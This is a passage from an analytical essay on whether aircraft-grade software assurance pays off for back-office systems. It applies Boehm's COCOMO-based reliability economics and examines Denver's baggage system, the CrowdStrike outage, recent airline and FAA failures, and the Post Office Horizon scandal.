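The formula leaves out the wages of the people who do the extra work. Moving from high to very high adds about 15% to the effort, while market risk more than triples, from 0.30 to 1.0. The added labour costs 16% of the price of ordinary development, and the added delay costs 70% of the potential market loss. Delay is therefore the larger cost whenever the company's potential market loss exceeds about a quarter of what it spends on the software, as it surely does for most products sold in competition.

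The higher ratings would be much easier to justify if labour were their only cost and delay added nothing. The high rating would then pay for itself if failures of the least careful version would cost the company at least 1.8 times as much as ordinary development, and the very high rating would do so at about 10 times. Under one of the earlier estimates, ordinary development of the 500,000-line billing system cost at most $4 million, so the thresholds would be about $7 million and $39 million.

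Aircraft-grade assurance is harder to justify, because it added 55% to 77% to the cost of ordinary development in the Brazilian project, while COCOMO's top rating adds only 26%. Flawless software could save at most the 2.25% of the loss that remains at the high rating. For level A to be worth the extra labour, failures of the least careful version would therefore have to cost 20 to 30 times as much as ordinary development, or $80 million to $120 million for the same billing system.

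Separate figures support the labour side of this calculation. The National Academies' *Critical Code* (2010) quotes a table by the software economist Capers Jones, in which projects that remove 90% of their defects devote 39% of their effort to testing, those that remove 96% devote 48%, and those that remove 99.9% devote 58%. If the rest of the work stays the same size, going from 90% to 96% raises total effort by 17%, close to the 15% that COCOMO II gives for a similar step. Going from 96% to 99.9% raises it by another 24% and leaves a fortieth as many defects. On these figures, software with very few defects takes longer to make but is not prohibitively expensive.

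It is less clear how much longer the project would take, since the keynote presents added effort as added time. COCOMO II has a separate formula for calendar time, in which time grows roughly as the cube root of effort because a bigger project gets a bigger team. By that formula, 54% more effort makes a project about 15% longer. Yet Boehm's market risk is 125 times as great at the very high rating as at the very low one. That may be right for companies racing to launch the first product of its kind, but it is hard to believe for a phone company replacing its billing program.

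Boehm's keynote has an example closer to back-office work, an order-processing system for a company called Sierra Mountainbikes, modelled on a similar project. The system takes two years and $6 million to build, including $2.1 million of hardware. In the first full year after completion it raises profits by $6.2 million, $3.2 million from lower running costs and the rest from extra sales. A month's delay therefore costs about $500,000. Going from nominal to very high would add 26% to the $3.9 million non-hardware cost, or about $1 million of labour. It would also delay completion by about two months by the cube-root rule, which would cost another $1 million.

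### When every competitor faces the same rule

Market risk depends on rivals being free to ship sooner. If a regulator made every billing company meet the same standard, none would lose customers to a faster, less careful competitor, and much of the market risk would disappear. In the commercial case, high would beat nominal once market risk fell to about a quarter of Boehm's figures, and very high would beat high only if it fell to about 2% of them.

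A common rule would probably not push it that low. Sierra Mountainbikes would still miss out on $3.2 million a year in running-cost savings while it waited. IBM's *When am I done testing?*, a sales paper with a similar formula, counts "lost efficiencies" alongside lost revenue as a cost of late release. Customers would also wait longer for the new system's benefits. A rule that binds competitors considerably strengthens the case for the high rating, but the case for aircraft-grade work still depends on very large losses.

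Careful testing may not always delay a product. NIST, the American standards agency, lists longer time to market among the effects of inadequate testing, presumably because teams lose time to faults they discover late. Where that happens, a somewhat higher rating reduces both risks. *Time to Market Wins*, a Columbia University computer science slide, says that good practice reduces the lifetime cost of software, but that reliability and security "don't build market share", however. In *The Economics of Software Dependability*, Boehm leaves open whether success in the market always rises with dependability.

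### Losses that the formula misses

S(L) covers only the software owner's losses. Counting the losses of customers and other outsiders would raise k, possibly past the threshold for a higher rating. If outsiders lose three dollars for every dollar the commercial company loses, the combined loss is four times Boehm's figure and the high rating becomes the best choice. Outsiders would have to lose more than 41 dollars for every dollar the company loses to justify the very high rating.

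Rare disasters cause a different problem, because the formula multiplies probability by size and so reduces every risk to its average. Suppose failures cost a company $1 million in an ordinary year, and a collapse costing an extra $500 million happens about once a century. The average loss is $6 million a year, but there is a 90% chance that the company's accounts for the past ten years contain no collapse and show losses of only $1 million a year. A commercial company that took S(L) from those accounts would choose nominal, although the average loss is six times as large and would justify high.

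Even an accurate average can mislead. If the company is worth $100 million, the collapse bankrupts it, and its owners lose $100 million rather than $500 million. Their average loss falls to $2 million a year, and creditors and customers bear the rest. But owners may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid bankruptcy, as people do when they buy insurance. The formula leaves out both considerations, and it works worst for events like a single faulty update that disables a whole industry.

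Karnavel and Dillibabu complain that COQUALMO does not weight defects, so a misspelt heading on an invoice counts as much as a wrong tax rate. It also leaves out the effort and time needed to fix defects. Boehm's S(L) partly makes up for the lack of weights, but only if the company already knows which defects are expensive.

### Later tests of the model

In an earlier account of the method, *Determining how much software assurance is enough?* (2005), Boehm and Huang acknowledged that its inputs, the probabilities and sizes of loss, are sometimes hard to quantify.

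Menzies and colleagues tested whether the approach made any practical difference. They simulated flight and ground software at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, using COCOMO to predict effort and time and COQUALMO to predict defects. A search program then looked for the project changes that best reduced either effort, time and defects together, or total risk as defined in a variant of Huang's model. Over 20 trials, the projects changed to reduce risk took no more calendar time than the others, but they needed more effort and ended up with more defects per thousand lines of code.

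The extra defects fit Boehm's view that a business should not try to remove every fault. The finding about time is harder to reconcile with a model that depends so heavily on delay, although it concerns the difference between two goals rather than the cost of a higher rating. The experiment also compared models with each other and did not check them against results at real companies. Menzies and colleagues filled gaps in Huang's formula with "engineering judgment", by which they meant "guesses", and they asked whether value-based methods were clear enough for anyone to prove them wrong. Spacecraft software is also a poor guide to billing software.

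Researchers still use the underlying cost models, but the formula's business figures deserve less trust. *iSNEAK* (2023) uses four COCOMO-like models to recommend changes to simulated NASA projects that would reduce risk, effort, defects and time, but it does not include lost sales. Boehm and Venson (2020) studied the cost of developing secure software and again relied on estimates from experts. A billing company could use the effort multipliers with some confidence, but it would have to estimate its own costs for a month's delay and a month of wrong bills.

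## Why frequent change and bought-in parts make the methods hard to transfer

The cost estimates so far cover only the work up to the first release. That is suitable for flight software because its makers settle the requirements early, know which computer will run the program, control nearly all of its components, rarely change it afterwards and sell the same product for use in hundreds of aircraft. Back-office systems lack most of these conditions, and each missing condition makes the evidence more expensive to produce or makes it go out of date sooner.

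| Condition | Billing | Airport signage | Baggage handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements settled early | No, because tariffs, taxes and contracts keep changing | Mostly | Often not, because airlines and architects revise them during construction |
| Known hardware | Partly | No, the screens use ordinary computers of various ages | Yes, but different at each airport |
| Few changes | No | Few to the display program, many to the operating system | Some, whenever an airline or a belt changes |
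| Control of every component | Partly | No | No, airlines and scanner makers control some of them |
| Many identical copies | Sometimes, though buyers customise them | Often | Rarely |

### Late and frequent changes

A change costs more when more evidence depends on the thing being changed. If a manufacturer rewords the spoiler requirement before anyone has designed from it, one review may be enough. If it makes the same change after certification, it must repeat every later step, from the low-level requirements to the coverage measurements. Industry officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that changing one line of safety-critical flight software can take a year and cost about $1 million. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2020) attributes this to the amount of testing and review.

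A phone company that changed its tariffs every month at that price would spend $12 million a year. Spread over ten million customers, that is $1.20 each, which is still small, though nearly five times the 25 cents a year for the original certification. The delay would do more damage, because a government may announce a new sales tax rate only a few months ahead, and a company that needed a year to change its program would charge the wrong tax until it finished. Combining many changes into one release would save money, since much of the cost is probably the same whether one line changes or fifty, but some customers would wait even longer for their new contracts to take effect.

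However, a tariff can be stored as data, separate from the program. *Beyond Tradition* (Ferreira Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar, 2023) describes a DO-178C category called parameter data items, which can include data that affect the software's behaviour without changing its executable code. If prices and tax rates are kept in a table, and the developer has shown that the program calculates correctly for every value the table may hold, only the table needs checking when a price changes. Another category, user-modifiable software, lets users make changes within set limits without review by the certification authority.

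Some changes can't be made by editing tables alone. A new kind of tariff, such as one that lets a family share an allowance, usually needs new code. Bad data can also do as much harm as bad code. The CrowdStrike update that disabled airport computers in 2024 was a data file, and the program that read it had not changed.

Ferreira Ribeiro and colleagues found nothing in DO-178C that rules out Agile development, in which a team builds and revises a program in short cycles, although the industry generally believes that the standard requires a fixed sequence of stages. Umer has proposed a framework that adapts Scrum, an Agile method, to aerospace. An Agile team can learn of a changed requirement sooner, but it still has to bring the requirements, code and tests back into agreement before each certified release.

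### Computers and components the owner cannot inspect

According to Ferreira and colleagues, evaluators working to DO-178C look for predictable use of resources such as memory and processor time. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) lists features that can make a program run unpredictably. They include dynamic allocation, in which a program claims memory while it runs, and out-of-order execution, in which the processor rearranges instructions to save time. Nearly every office computer does both, which makes predictable use of resources difficult to achieve. The FAA advises developers to identify a remedy for each feature and to analyse the effect of any change of processor. An airport that replaced its display computers in batches would have to repeat that analysis for every new model.

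The operating system is a bigger obstacle, because the airport usually can't see its source code. Even with access, producing level A evidence for ten million lines would cost $2 billion at the Brazilian project's rate of five lines a day and $1,000 per day. Desktop operating systems generally have more than ten million lines. *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020) notes that some of the standard's objectives make it difficult to reuse software developed outside it. One likely reason is that testers must write their tests from detailed requirements, which a commercial vendor may never have written.

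Whether buyers can share this work depends on the standard. Ferreira and colleagues compare certification schemes partly by "composition", which is how far a scheme lets developers combine evidence about separate parts, such as an operating system and the database that runs on it. If a scheme didn't allow this, every airport that wanted certified signs would have to examine the same operating system again.

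In baggage handling, some components belong to other companies. An airline does not have to ask the airport before changing the messages its check-in system sends. The FAA's list of things to analyse after a change includes interfaces and inputs, so a new message format at one airline could require the airport to re-verify software it had not changed.

Aircraft makers are losing some of this control too. GAO found that aircraft systems may contain commercial software, and that this software will probably need ongoing updates unless engineers isolate it completely from outside networks.

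### One building, one system

A manufacturer that spends $25 million on evidence and sells 1,000 aircraft adds $25,000 to the cost of each. Most baggage systems are built only once because the belt layout depends on the building.

Because each baggage system is one-off, the cost of assurance can't be spread over many copies, but it is ultimately spread over passengers. At an airport with 16 million boardings a year, $25 million spread over ten years comes to 16 cents a boarding. At one with 500,000 boardings, it comes to $5. That baggage systems are one-off is therefore a strong argument against aircraft-grade assurance at small airports but a weak one at large airports.

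### Denver's baggage system

The automated baggage system at Denver International Airport lacked nearly all of these conditions. The city planned to open the airport in October 1993. In April 1990 a consulting firm was concerned that there was too little time to build and test an automated system for the whole airport. A second firm, Breier Neidle Patrone Associates, agreed in August, and the city chose a conventional system in which small tractors, called tugs, pull carts of bags.

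The city reversed that decision in July 1991. According to GAO's fact sheet *Denver International Airport* (1995), the aviation director wanted one system for all the concourses, and baggage experts from United and American Airlines had given assurances that it could be ready in time. United had just agreed to a 30-year lease and wanted automation for its own concourse. Gryszkowiec told Congress on GAO's behalf that the city had chosen the riskiest of the five options its consultant had compared (*Denver International Airport*, 1995). In November 1991 the airlines pointed out that the project's master schedule had the baggage system finishing in mid-1994.

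BAE Automated Systems won the final contract, worth $195.6 million, in May 1992, 17 months before the planned opening. Its design had more than 17 miles of track, 4,000 carts, 5,000 electric motors and over 150 computers and servers, according to GAO's *New Denver Airport* (1994). The carts were to travel at up to 24 miles an hour and get bags to the aircraft within 20 minutes.

The city started asking for construction bids in 1989 without formally consulting the airlines, so the airlines' requests came late. Between August 1992 and June 1993, the city issued five change orders to the baggage contract. One moved carousels and lifts in the terminal and cut the price by $23 million, and another altered one side of Concourse C for $7.2 million. BAE complained that the city's indecision about the building had forced it to redesign the curbside equipment several times. In March 1993, the city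 postponed the opening from October to late December. Two months later, a city engineer noted that BAE had not begun the software for a key system that would route the carts.

The first large-scale test, in February 1994, had major failures. Bags went to the wrong places or fell out of the carts, and the carts jammed. After four postponements, the airport opened on 28 February 1995, 16 months late. The automated system handled only United's outbound and odd-sized bags, and the other concourses used tugs and carts.

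GAO's accounts differ on the cause of the early delays. Gryszkowiec attributed the first two, which moved the opening to March 1994, to unfinished construction, while the fact sheet also cites the baggage system. Both attribute the remaining delay of almost a year to the baggage system. The Christian Science Monitor's *Opening of Denver's New Airport Delayed* reported that the flight information screens and about 25 security doors also weren't working when the city abandoned the March date.

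The baggage bill rose from about $195 million to more than $290 million, roughly the original contract plus $35 million for modifications and $63 million for the conventional system. In October 1994 GAO estimated the total cost of the delay to the airport and airlines at about $360 million:

| Cost of delay to February 1995 | Millions |
|---|---|
| Operating deficit, including debt payments | $230 |
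| Alternative baggage system and modifications, as then estimated | $86 |
| Income the new airport would have earned | $37 |
| Fees for issuing more bonds | $8 |

These costs overlap with the higher baggage bill, so the two can't be added together. They also overlap with the $300 million of extra interest during construction that GAO's *Denver International Airport*, a separate report with the same title as the fact sheet, attributes to the delay.

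Calleam's *Denver International Airport Baggage System Case Study* gives the cost as $1.1 million a day. That matches the $33 million a month in interest, maintenance and operating costs in the Los Angeles Times' *Denver Airport to Bypass Balky Baggage Mover*. GAO's figure for the deficit in the second half of 1994 is lower, at $18.75 million a month, because it subtracts other income, including the surplus from the old airport, which was still open.

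Problems continued after the opening. One December, a software fault took down the entire system during tests before Christmas, according to Aviation Week's *Denver Automated Baggage System Down, United Says*. No other airline used the system. United abandoned it in 2005 to save $1 million a month in maintenance, and said its baggage handlers made fewer mistakes (The New York Times' *Denver Airport Saw the Future. It Didn't Work* (2005)).

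### Whether stricter assurance would have saved Denver

Aircraft-grade methods would probably have caught some of the software faults. After one jam, the system restarted without a record of which carts were full and loaded more bags into them. Requiring the system to recover that information after a stoppage, and testing it by interrupting it mid-operation, should have exposed the mistake well before the airport was due to open. Elsewhere, the system kept unloading bags onto a jammed conveyor because a light sensor couldn't detect the pile. Aircraft engineers routinely ask what a program will do when a sensor is wrong, so they would probably have caught this fault too.

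Many of the other problems were mechanical or electrical, and better evidence about the software would not have corrected them. When carts collided, the front bumper of one could slide under the back bumper of the next and lock the two together. Power surges tripped circuit breakers during the tests, and carts tipped over on sharp corners. The trade magazine Machine Design reported that each cart weighed 300 pounds and was supposed to load and unload while moving at 19 miles an hour.

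The system was also too ambitious. De Neufville (1994) argued in *The baggage system at Denver*, from theory and industrial experience, that new, complex systems have difficulty performing acceptably when they run close to capacity. He predicted that United would make this one "work" by drastically reducing its complexity and performance. In November 1994 the city formally lowered the required speed on each line from 65 to 30 bags a minute.

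Denver's schedule also left no time for stricter work. The Brazilian flight control program took 54 months, while Denver allowed 17 for the track, motors and software together. The two projects are too different to compare closely, but producing level A evidence would have made an October 1993 opening less likely. The expense would not have been an obstacle, since $25 million was about 40 days of the airport's deficit in late 1994.

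Assurance might have helped most by stopping the project early. Ferreira and colleagues describe evaluators who examine aviation software at four stages of development, backed by an authority that can withhold approval. An evaluator with that power would hardly have let the project continue in May 1993 without its routing software. But two consultants and the airlines had already told the city that the schedule would not work, so it needed someone who could refuse permission more than it needed further evidence. A refusal in 1991 would have left the city with tugs and carts and no need for aircraft-grade software. The scope, schedule and late changes explain more of the failure than weak verification does.

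### Security updates

A billing error tends to do similar harm each month until someone fixes it, but a security flaw can become much more dangerous on the day it becomes public, because any attacker can then try to use it. The owner may need to install a correction within hours, but at the pace industry officials described to GAO, a certified program could remain exposed for a year.

Airliners rely heavily on isolation to limit this risk. Their designers separate the flight controls from other systems, and the flight information that passengers see reaches the cabin through a one-way channel. GAO wrote in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) that there were still no reports of successful attacks on avionics in July 2026, but it warned that growing connections between systems give attackers more opportunities. Billing companies can't fully copy this isolation because their systems must accept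 payments and usage records from outside. An airport could isolate its signs more easily, but they still need live data from the central database.

Security certification has the same difficulty. Common Criteria allows a vendor to make minor changes to a certified product through a "maintenance update", without repeating the full evaluation. *sec-certs* (2023) examined 25 such updates to products that had acquired at least one known vulnerability since certification. One update, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was certified. Another left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the instructions to keep it switched off. The vendors may have offered uncertified fixes sooner, but their customers would then have had to choose between a certified version and a safer one.

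Aviation's own rules for security changes also need improvement. AIA (2022), an American manufacturers' group, complained in *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity Change Impact Assessment* that what a developer must submit under the guidance depends on how serious a threat to the product would be, rather than on what the developer has changed. A small correction to an important system can therefore require as much paperwork as a large one. The group expected the standards bodies to revise the guidance.

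Faster installation would solve only part of the problem, because someone still has to establish that each patch is correct. *Patchlings* (2026) presents a way to patch software in car controllers while they are running, and suggests that it could also suit aerospace and medical devices. Makers of such systems have avoided doing this partly because a patch might disrupt the program's behaviour or timing unpredictably. Even if the technique removes that danger, an owner who skips checking the patch to save time risks installing a faulty one everywhere at once.

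### Re-verifying only what changed

Developers can change software without redoing all the assurance work. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls for a "change impact analysis", and EASA keeps its guidance consistent with the FAA's as far as practicable. The developer identifies the changes, works out what else they affect, decides what to verify again, does that verification and records the result. The FAA's best-practice advice adds that the analysis should cover development tools, hardware, configuration data and all the code that the change affects, including code that the developer hasn't edited.

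A billing company that changes how its program rounds sales tax may edit only one line, but it has to retest invoices, refunds and the monthly accounts because they all use the result. It doesn't have to retest the part that stores customers' addresses. If earlier programmers had copied the tax calculation into twenty places, or let any part of the program overwrite any other part's data, an analysis of what the change affects could exclude very little from retesting. Old billing programs extended over many years would probably benefit least from this analysis.

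Impact analysis prevents small changes from costing as much as a new program, but they still appear to be expensive. The estimate of $1 million for one line comes from an industry that already uses the analysis.

### Partitions and stable parts

Partitioning makes the effects of a change easier to contain. It gives each program on a shared computer its own memory and share of processor time, so a fault in one should not disturb the others. *Reducing Certification Granularity to Increase Adaptability of Avionics Software* (2013) explains that incremental certification has reduced the unit of approval from a whole module to one partition. The paper proposes an even smaller unit, so that a developer could adapt part of an application to a particular client or aircraft without recertifying the rest. A company that sells one billing product to many clients, each with its own contracts, has a similar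 problem.

A billing company could use partitioning to assure only the code that rarely changes, such as ledger arithmetic. Debits must equal credits, the lines of an invoice must add up to its total, and each payment must reduce a balance exactly once, whatever the tariff. If these functions took 10,000 of the system's 500,000 lines, level A evidence at the Brazilian rate would cost about $2 million, compared with $100 million for the whole system. An airport could do the same with a small program that blanks a screen when its gate data are too old.

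The owner also needs evidence that the barriers between partitions work. On an ordinary computer the operating system maintains these barriers, so the owner can't vouch for them without vouching for the operating system. Running the assured part on its own small computer avoids most of this difficulty, provided the assured part checks everything the other programs send it.

But most of the failures may occur outside the stable parts. Even a perfectly assured ledger would record a wrong charge if the tariff program sent it one.

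## What back-office failures cost and who pays

A company has a financial reason to improve its software only to the extent that it bears the losses when the software fails. The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is the best source of figures on who bears those losses, partly because airlines, insurers and CrowdStrike have been arguing about them in court since.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Falcon, CrowdStrike's security program, runs in the innermost part of Windows, where a fault stops the whole computer. It recognises attacks using rules in data files, which the company updates often. According to Communications of the ACM's *How CrowdStrike Stopped Everything*, the program was built to take 20 fields of input, and the new file supplied 21. When the program tried to read the 21st, it read past the memory that held the other 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's review found that the mismatch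 had done no harm for months because earlier files accepted any value in the extra field, so the program never had to read it.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many machines were crashing every time they started, before they could download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. About 99% were working again by 29 July. Microsoft estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows, but CrowdStrike's customers include many large organisations whose work other people depend on.

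*The CrowdStrike IT Outage Carries Lessons for Regulators* (Walsh, 2024), by the head of the airline association IATA, reports that the outage hit booking, check-in, baggage and crew scheduling at airports. Aircraft systems and air traffic control kept working. Ground staff wrote boarding passes by hand, and signs at New York's LaGuardia showed the Windows error screen. Outside aviation, Sky News went off the air, the US Social Security Administration closed its offices for a day, and some London taxis could take only cash. Hospitals postponed procedures, and emergency call centres lost service for hours. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks they scanned.

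Published counts of cancelled flights look inconsistent because they cover different periods. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan's essay *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* gives nearly 7,000 worldwide, which must be an early count. Walsh gives around 10,000 by the end of the weekend, and nearly 36,000 delays by Friday afternoon. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights, but its disruption lasted well into the following week, so the final worldwide total was higher than 10,000.

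### What the outage cost

Delta's chief executive put the airline's loss at $500 million, according to the Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). Delta later reported $550 million in lost revenue and extra costs, but Gizmodo notes that it also saved $50 million on fuel. The net loss is therefore still $500 million, or about $71,000 for each cancelled flight.

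United Airlines cancelled more than 1,600 flights, about 12% of its schedule. It claims a covered loss of $113.7 million, also about $71,000 a flight, in a lawsuit described in Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). The match is partly luck, since United's figure includes only losses it says its insurance covers, and both airlines had a reason to claim as much as they could. Still, $71,000 is a rough price for cancelling a flight in an outage of this kind.

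The best-known estimate of the total comes from Parametrix, an insurance company that monitors cloud services. It modelled the cost of downtime to the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and put it at $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. Airlines accounted for $860 million of that and healthcare for more than twice as much. Delta's and United's own figures add up to $614 million, which would leave about $250 million for the other four airlines in the model. That is plausible because those four recovered much faster than Delta.

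CrowdStrike lost far less. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts, reports outage expenses of $60.1 million in the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the following year, net of insurance. These figures don't appear to include the discounts and free services it offered to keep customers.

| Who lost | Amount | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | $178 million | Its accounts for two years |
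| United | $114 million | Its claim in court |
| Delta | $500 million | Its own estimate, less fuel savings |
| Six large US airlines | $860 million | Parametrix's model |
| Fortune 500 except Microsoft | $5.4 billion | Parametrix's model |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. They also leave out foreign companies, small businesses, public hospitals and passengers. United says it stranded more than 200,000 people and spent $20.4 million on their meals, hotels, transport, refunds and travel credits, or about $100 per person. A passenger who lost ten hours and valued each hour at $30 would have lost $300 in time alone. For Delta's 1.4 million affected passengers, that would be $420 million, nearly as much as Delta says it lost.

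### Later failures at airports and airlines

In September 2025, criminals attacked MUSE, a Collins Aerospace system that lets airlines share check-in desks and boarding gates. They used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. MUSE is a shared component, software that many otherwise separate systems depend on, so the attack disrupted Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports at once. Brussels asked airlines to cancel about 140 of the 276 departures scheduled for the Monday after the attack.

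Collins's parent company, RTX, told investors it did not expect a material effect on its results. Collins, which absorbed Rockwell Collins in 2018, also makes certified flight-deck equipment, so it had engineers who could do aircraft-grade work. But DO-178C deals mainly with mistakes rather than deliberate attacks, so level A evidence for the check-in software might not have kept the criminals out.

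Three more failures followed in the United States within six weeks in autumn 2026. On 5 October, passengers of both United and Delta had trouble boarding, and the airlines' websites and apps worked only intermittently, according to *Major US airlines recovering after technology issues caused problems* (Skores, 2026). On 16 November, United's pilots lost access to the data they need to work out a safe take-off, and *United Airlines Outage Disrupts Departing Flights Just Days After FAA Failure* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that hundreds of flights left late. Losing the data was safer than getting wrong data, because a wrong take-off speed can cause an accident.

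The largest of the three was the nationwide ground stop of 13 November. It is a borderline case of back-office failure, because air traffic control directly controls a hazard but the trouble began in the telecommunications network that serves it. According to an FAA statement reproduced in Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), a flood of data disrupted radar feeds and radio at 17 of the agency's 22 en route control centres. The FAA halted departures from about 3:30 p.m. until 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. Some radar and radio kept working, and all the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely.

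The FAA counted 12,462 cancellations that day, 9,082 of them by major airlines, but said the ground stop did not directly cause them all. *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026) gives a figure of nearly 20,000, which probably includes later days. At $71,000 a flight, the major airlines' cancellations that Friday would have cost them roughly $650 million, or less if some of those flights would not have run anyway.

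The organisations involved have explained the flood in different ways:

| Source | Explanation |
|---|---|
| FAA, mid-November | Excess data from two sites destabilised old equipment |
| Juniper, which made the routers | The new router worked as its installer had configured it |
| L3Harris, which runs the network, 30 November | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent change from copper to fibre made this worse |
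| Bryan Bedford, head of the FAA, 1 December | A "bad installation", in which a fault in the fibre line kept the router from configuring itself |
| Sean Duffy, transport secretary, 2 December | L3Harris configured the router wrongly and did not monitor the network well enough |

*New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) gives the companies' accounts. Bedford's account comes from *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (ABC News, 2026), and Duffy's comes from *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (ABC News, 2026).

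These explanations are compatible. A badly configured router could also conflict with neighbouring equipment, and a fault in the fibre line could expose the problem. The dispute is over who is responsible. L3Harris has asked the router's maker for a software change, the maker points to the installer, and the government blames L3Harris, though Duffy admitted that the FAA's own oversight was "not to the level we should have".

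The FAA at first attributed the instability to its old network. But L3Harris had been installing a new router at one of the two sites, in El Dorado, Arkansas, and the trouble stopped when the company blocked both sites. The flood was only about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, so the failure was partly that the network couldn't contain a small fault. Hanson reports a precedent from 2009, when a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, now part of L3Harris, started an outage that delayed 820 flights. The Department of Transportation has asked its inspector general to investigate, among other things, whether L3Harris misrepresented its pre-installation testing.

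### The Post Office's Horizon system

A company can't always correct back-office mistakes afterwards with a refund, though the case against expensive assurance relies heavily on the claim that it can. Britain's Post Office is a severe counterexample. From 1999, it required the sub-postmasters who ran its local branches to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by the computer company now known as Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting.

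Some of the shortfalls did not exist. In 2015, a sub-postmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland tried to record the transfer of £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. The screen froze, and each further press of the enter key recorded the transfer again. Horizon then showed £32,000, so £24,000 appeared to be missing.

British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015, in many cases on evidence from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. Others were never prosecuted but lost their savings. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton over a shortfall of about £25,000 and won, and the £321,000 in legal costs bankrupted him. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls and had done so many times. In 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds of the convictions. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, reported in July 2025 that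 at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

The Horizon convictions resulted from the Post Office's conduct and the law as well as from software faults. The Post Office kept prosecuting after people inside it and at Fujitsu knew about some of the bugs, and it failed to disclose them to defendants. Since 2000, English courts had presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and sub-postmasters had no access to Fujitsu's fault records. Assurance produces such evidence, including records of known problems. A defence lawyer with an aircraft-style assurance file on Horizon would have had plenty to show a jury, though the Post Office might not have handed over the file.

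Taxpayers paid most of the bill for the harm because the government owns the Post Office. Victims had received more than £1 billion by mid-2025. In January 2024, Fujitsu's head of European operations accepted a "moral obligation" to contribute.

### The externality argument

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that caused it, such as the damage done when a factory pollutes a river. Schneier and Raghavan make a similar argument about software suppliers, which they say earn more by embedding themselves deep in customers' systems and spending little on precautions. "Being slow and careful is unprofitable," they write, at least in the short term. When the software fails, the supplier pays only a fraction of what the economy loses, so market pressure is too weak to make it change.

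They predicted that any penalties would be mild, because share prices recover, class actions settle and insurance covers losses. CrowdStrike's shares lost more than a third of their value in about two weeks but recovered within months. A court dismissed the shareholders' class action in January 2026, so CrowdStrike didn't have to settle it. The company offered settlements to some customers, but it called the amounts immaterial and expected its insurers to cover them. For the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, CrowdStrike (2026) reported a first-quarter record of $256 million in new annual recurring revenue and "continued strong retention" of customers.

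Suppose a precaution would lower the annual chance of another such outage by one percentage point. On average, it would save CrowdStrike $1.8 million a year, and CrowdStrike and the Fortune 500 together about $56 million. If the precaution cost $10 million a year, CrowdStrike would lose money by adopting it, even though the total benefit would be more than five times the cost. If an ordinary commercial company counted outside losses of this size along with its own, Boehm's formula would justify the high reliability rating, but not the very high one.

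### Where the argument is weak

CrowdStrike's customers were parties to the transaction. Delta chose the product, agreed to the contract and could have paid for spare systems or insisted on better terms, so an economist might call its $500 million loss a badly managed business risk rather than an externality. Schneier and Raghavan acknowledge that the customers also lacked backups, because backups too reduce short-term profit. On the economist's stricter view, the externality is the harm to passengers, patients and others who never dealt with CrowdStrike, and there is no good estimate of the total.

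But customers can manage a risk only if they know about it. CrowdStrike let them delay new versions of the Falcon program and try them on a few machines first, yet it sent its data files to everyone at once, whatever settings they had chosen. Customers who used those settings could reasonably have thought they were protected against a bad update. In its lawsuit, Delta says that CrowdStrike installed the update without its knowledge or consent.

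The obvious precautions against the CrowdStrike outage were cheap. Schneier and Raghavan say the outage would have been minor if CrowdStrike had used a staged release, sending the update to 1% of users, then 10%, and then everyone. They call this much more expensive, say it can take months for complex software, and conclude that an executive would "correctly" decide to take the chance. That may be true of large changes to complicated programs, but the faulty file crashed machines almost immediately, so even an hour's wait after the first 1% would have revealed the problem. John Marcato, an IT executive quoted in Communications of the ACM, says a careful staged release can still be complete in under a week.

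CrowdStrike's own loss of $178 million would have paid for a great deal of testing and staging, and the company began releasing these files in stages after the outage. Not doing so earlier was probably just a mistake about its own interests, which companies make even when they bear the whole cost of their errors. The externality, the share of losses that falls on others, explains much better why a supplier would refuse to spend tens of millions on stricter work.

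Readers of Schneier on Security also objected that a staged release delays most customers' protection against new attacks. One wrote that attackers can begin using a flaw within 20 minutes after its patch is released.

Another reader said that plenty of companies in the same market still release software carefully, and gave the internet company Cloudflare as an example. In November 2025, Cloudflare spread an oversized data file across its network, which crashed the program that read it and took many websites offline. So even a company this reader considered careful made much the same mistake. The reader also blamed compliance rules that more or less oblige hospitals and airlines to install such products. If so, a supplier faces less pressure to be reliable because some of its customers feel they can't do without it.

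### What CrowdStrike's contract allows

The day after the outage, engineers on a mailing list quoted CrowdStrike's standard terms. The company promised to perform its services professionally and in line with industry standards. It also said its tools were "not fault-tolerant" and not meant for air traffic control, life support, communication systems or any use in which a failure could cause death, serious injury or property damage. Read literally, these terms excluded some of the emergency call centres and hospital systems that failed. One engineer asked whether a program that can strand millions of people has become safety-critical, whatever its makers intended.

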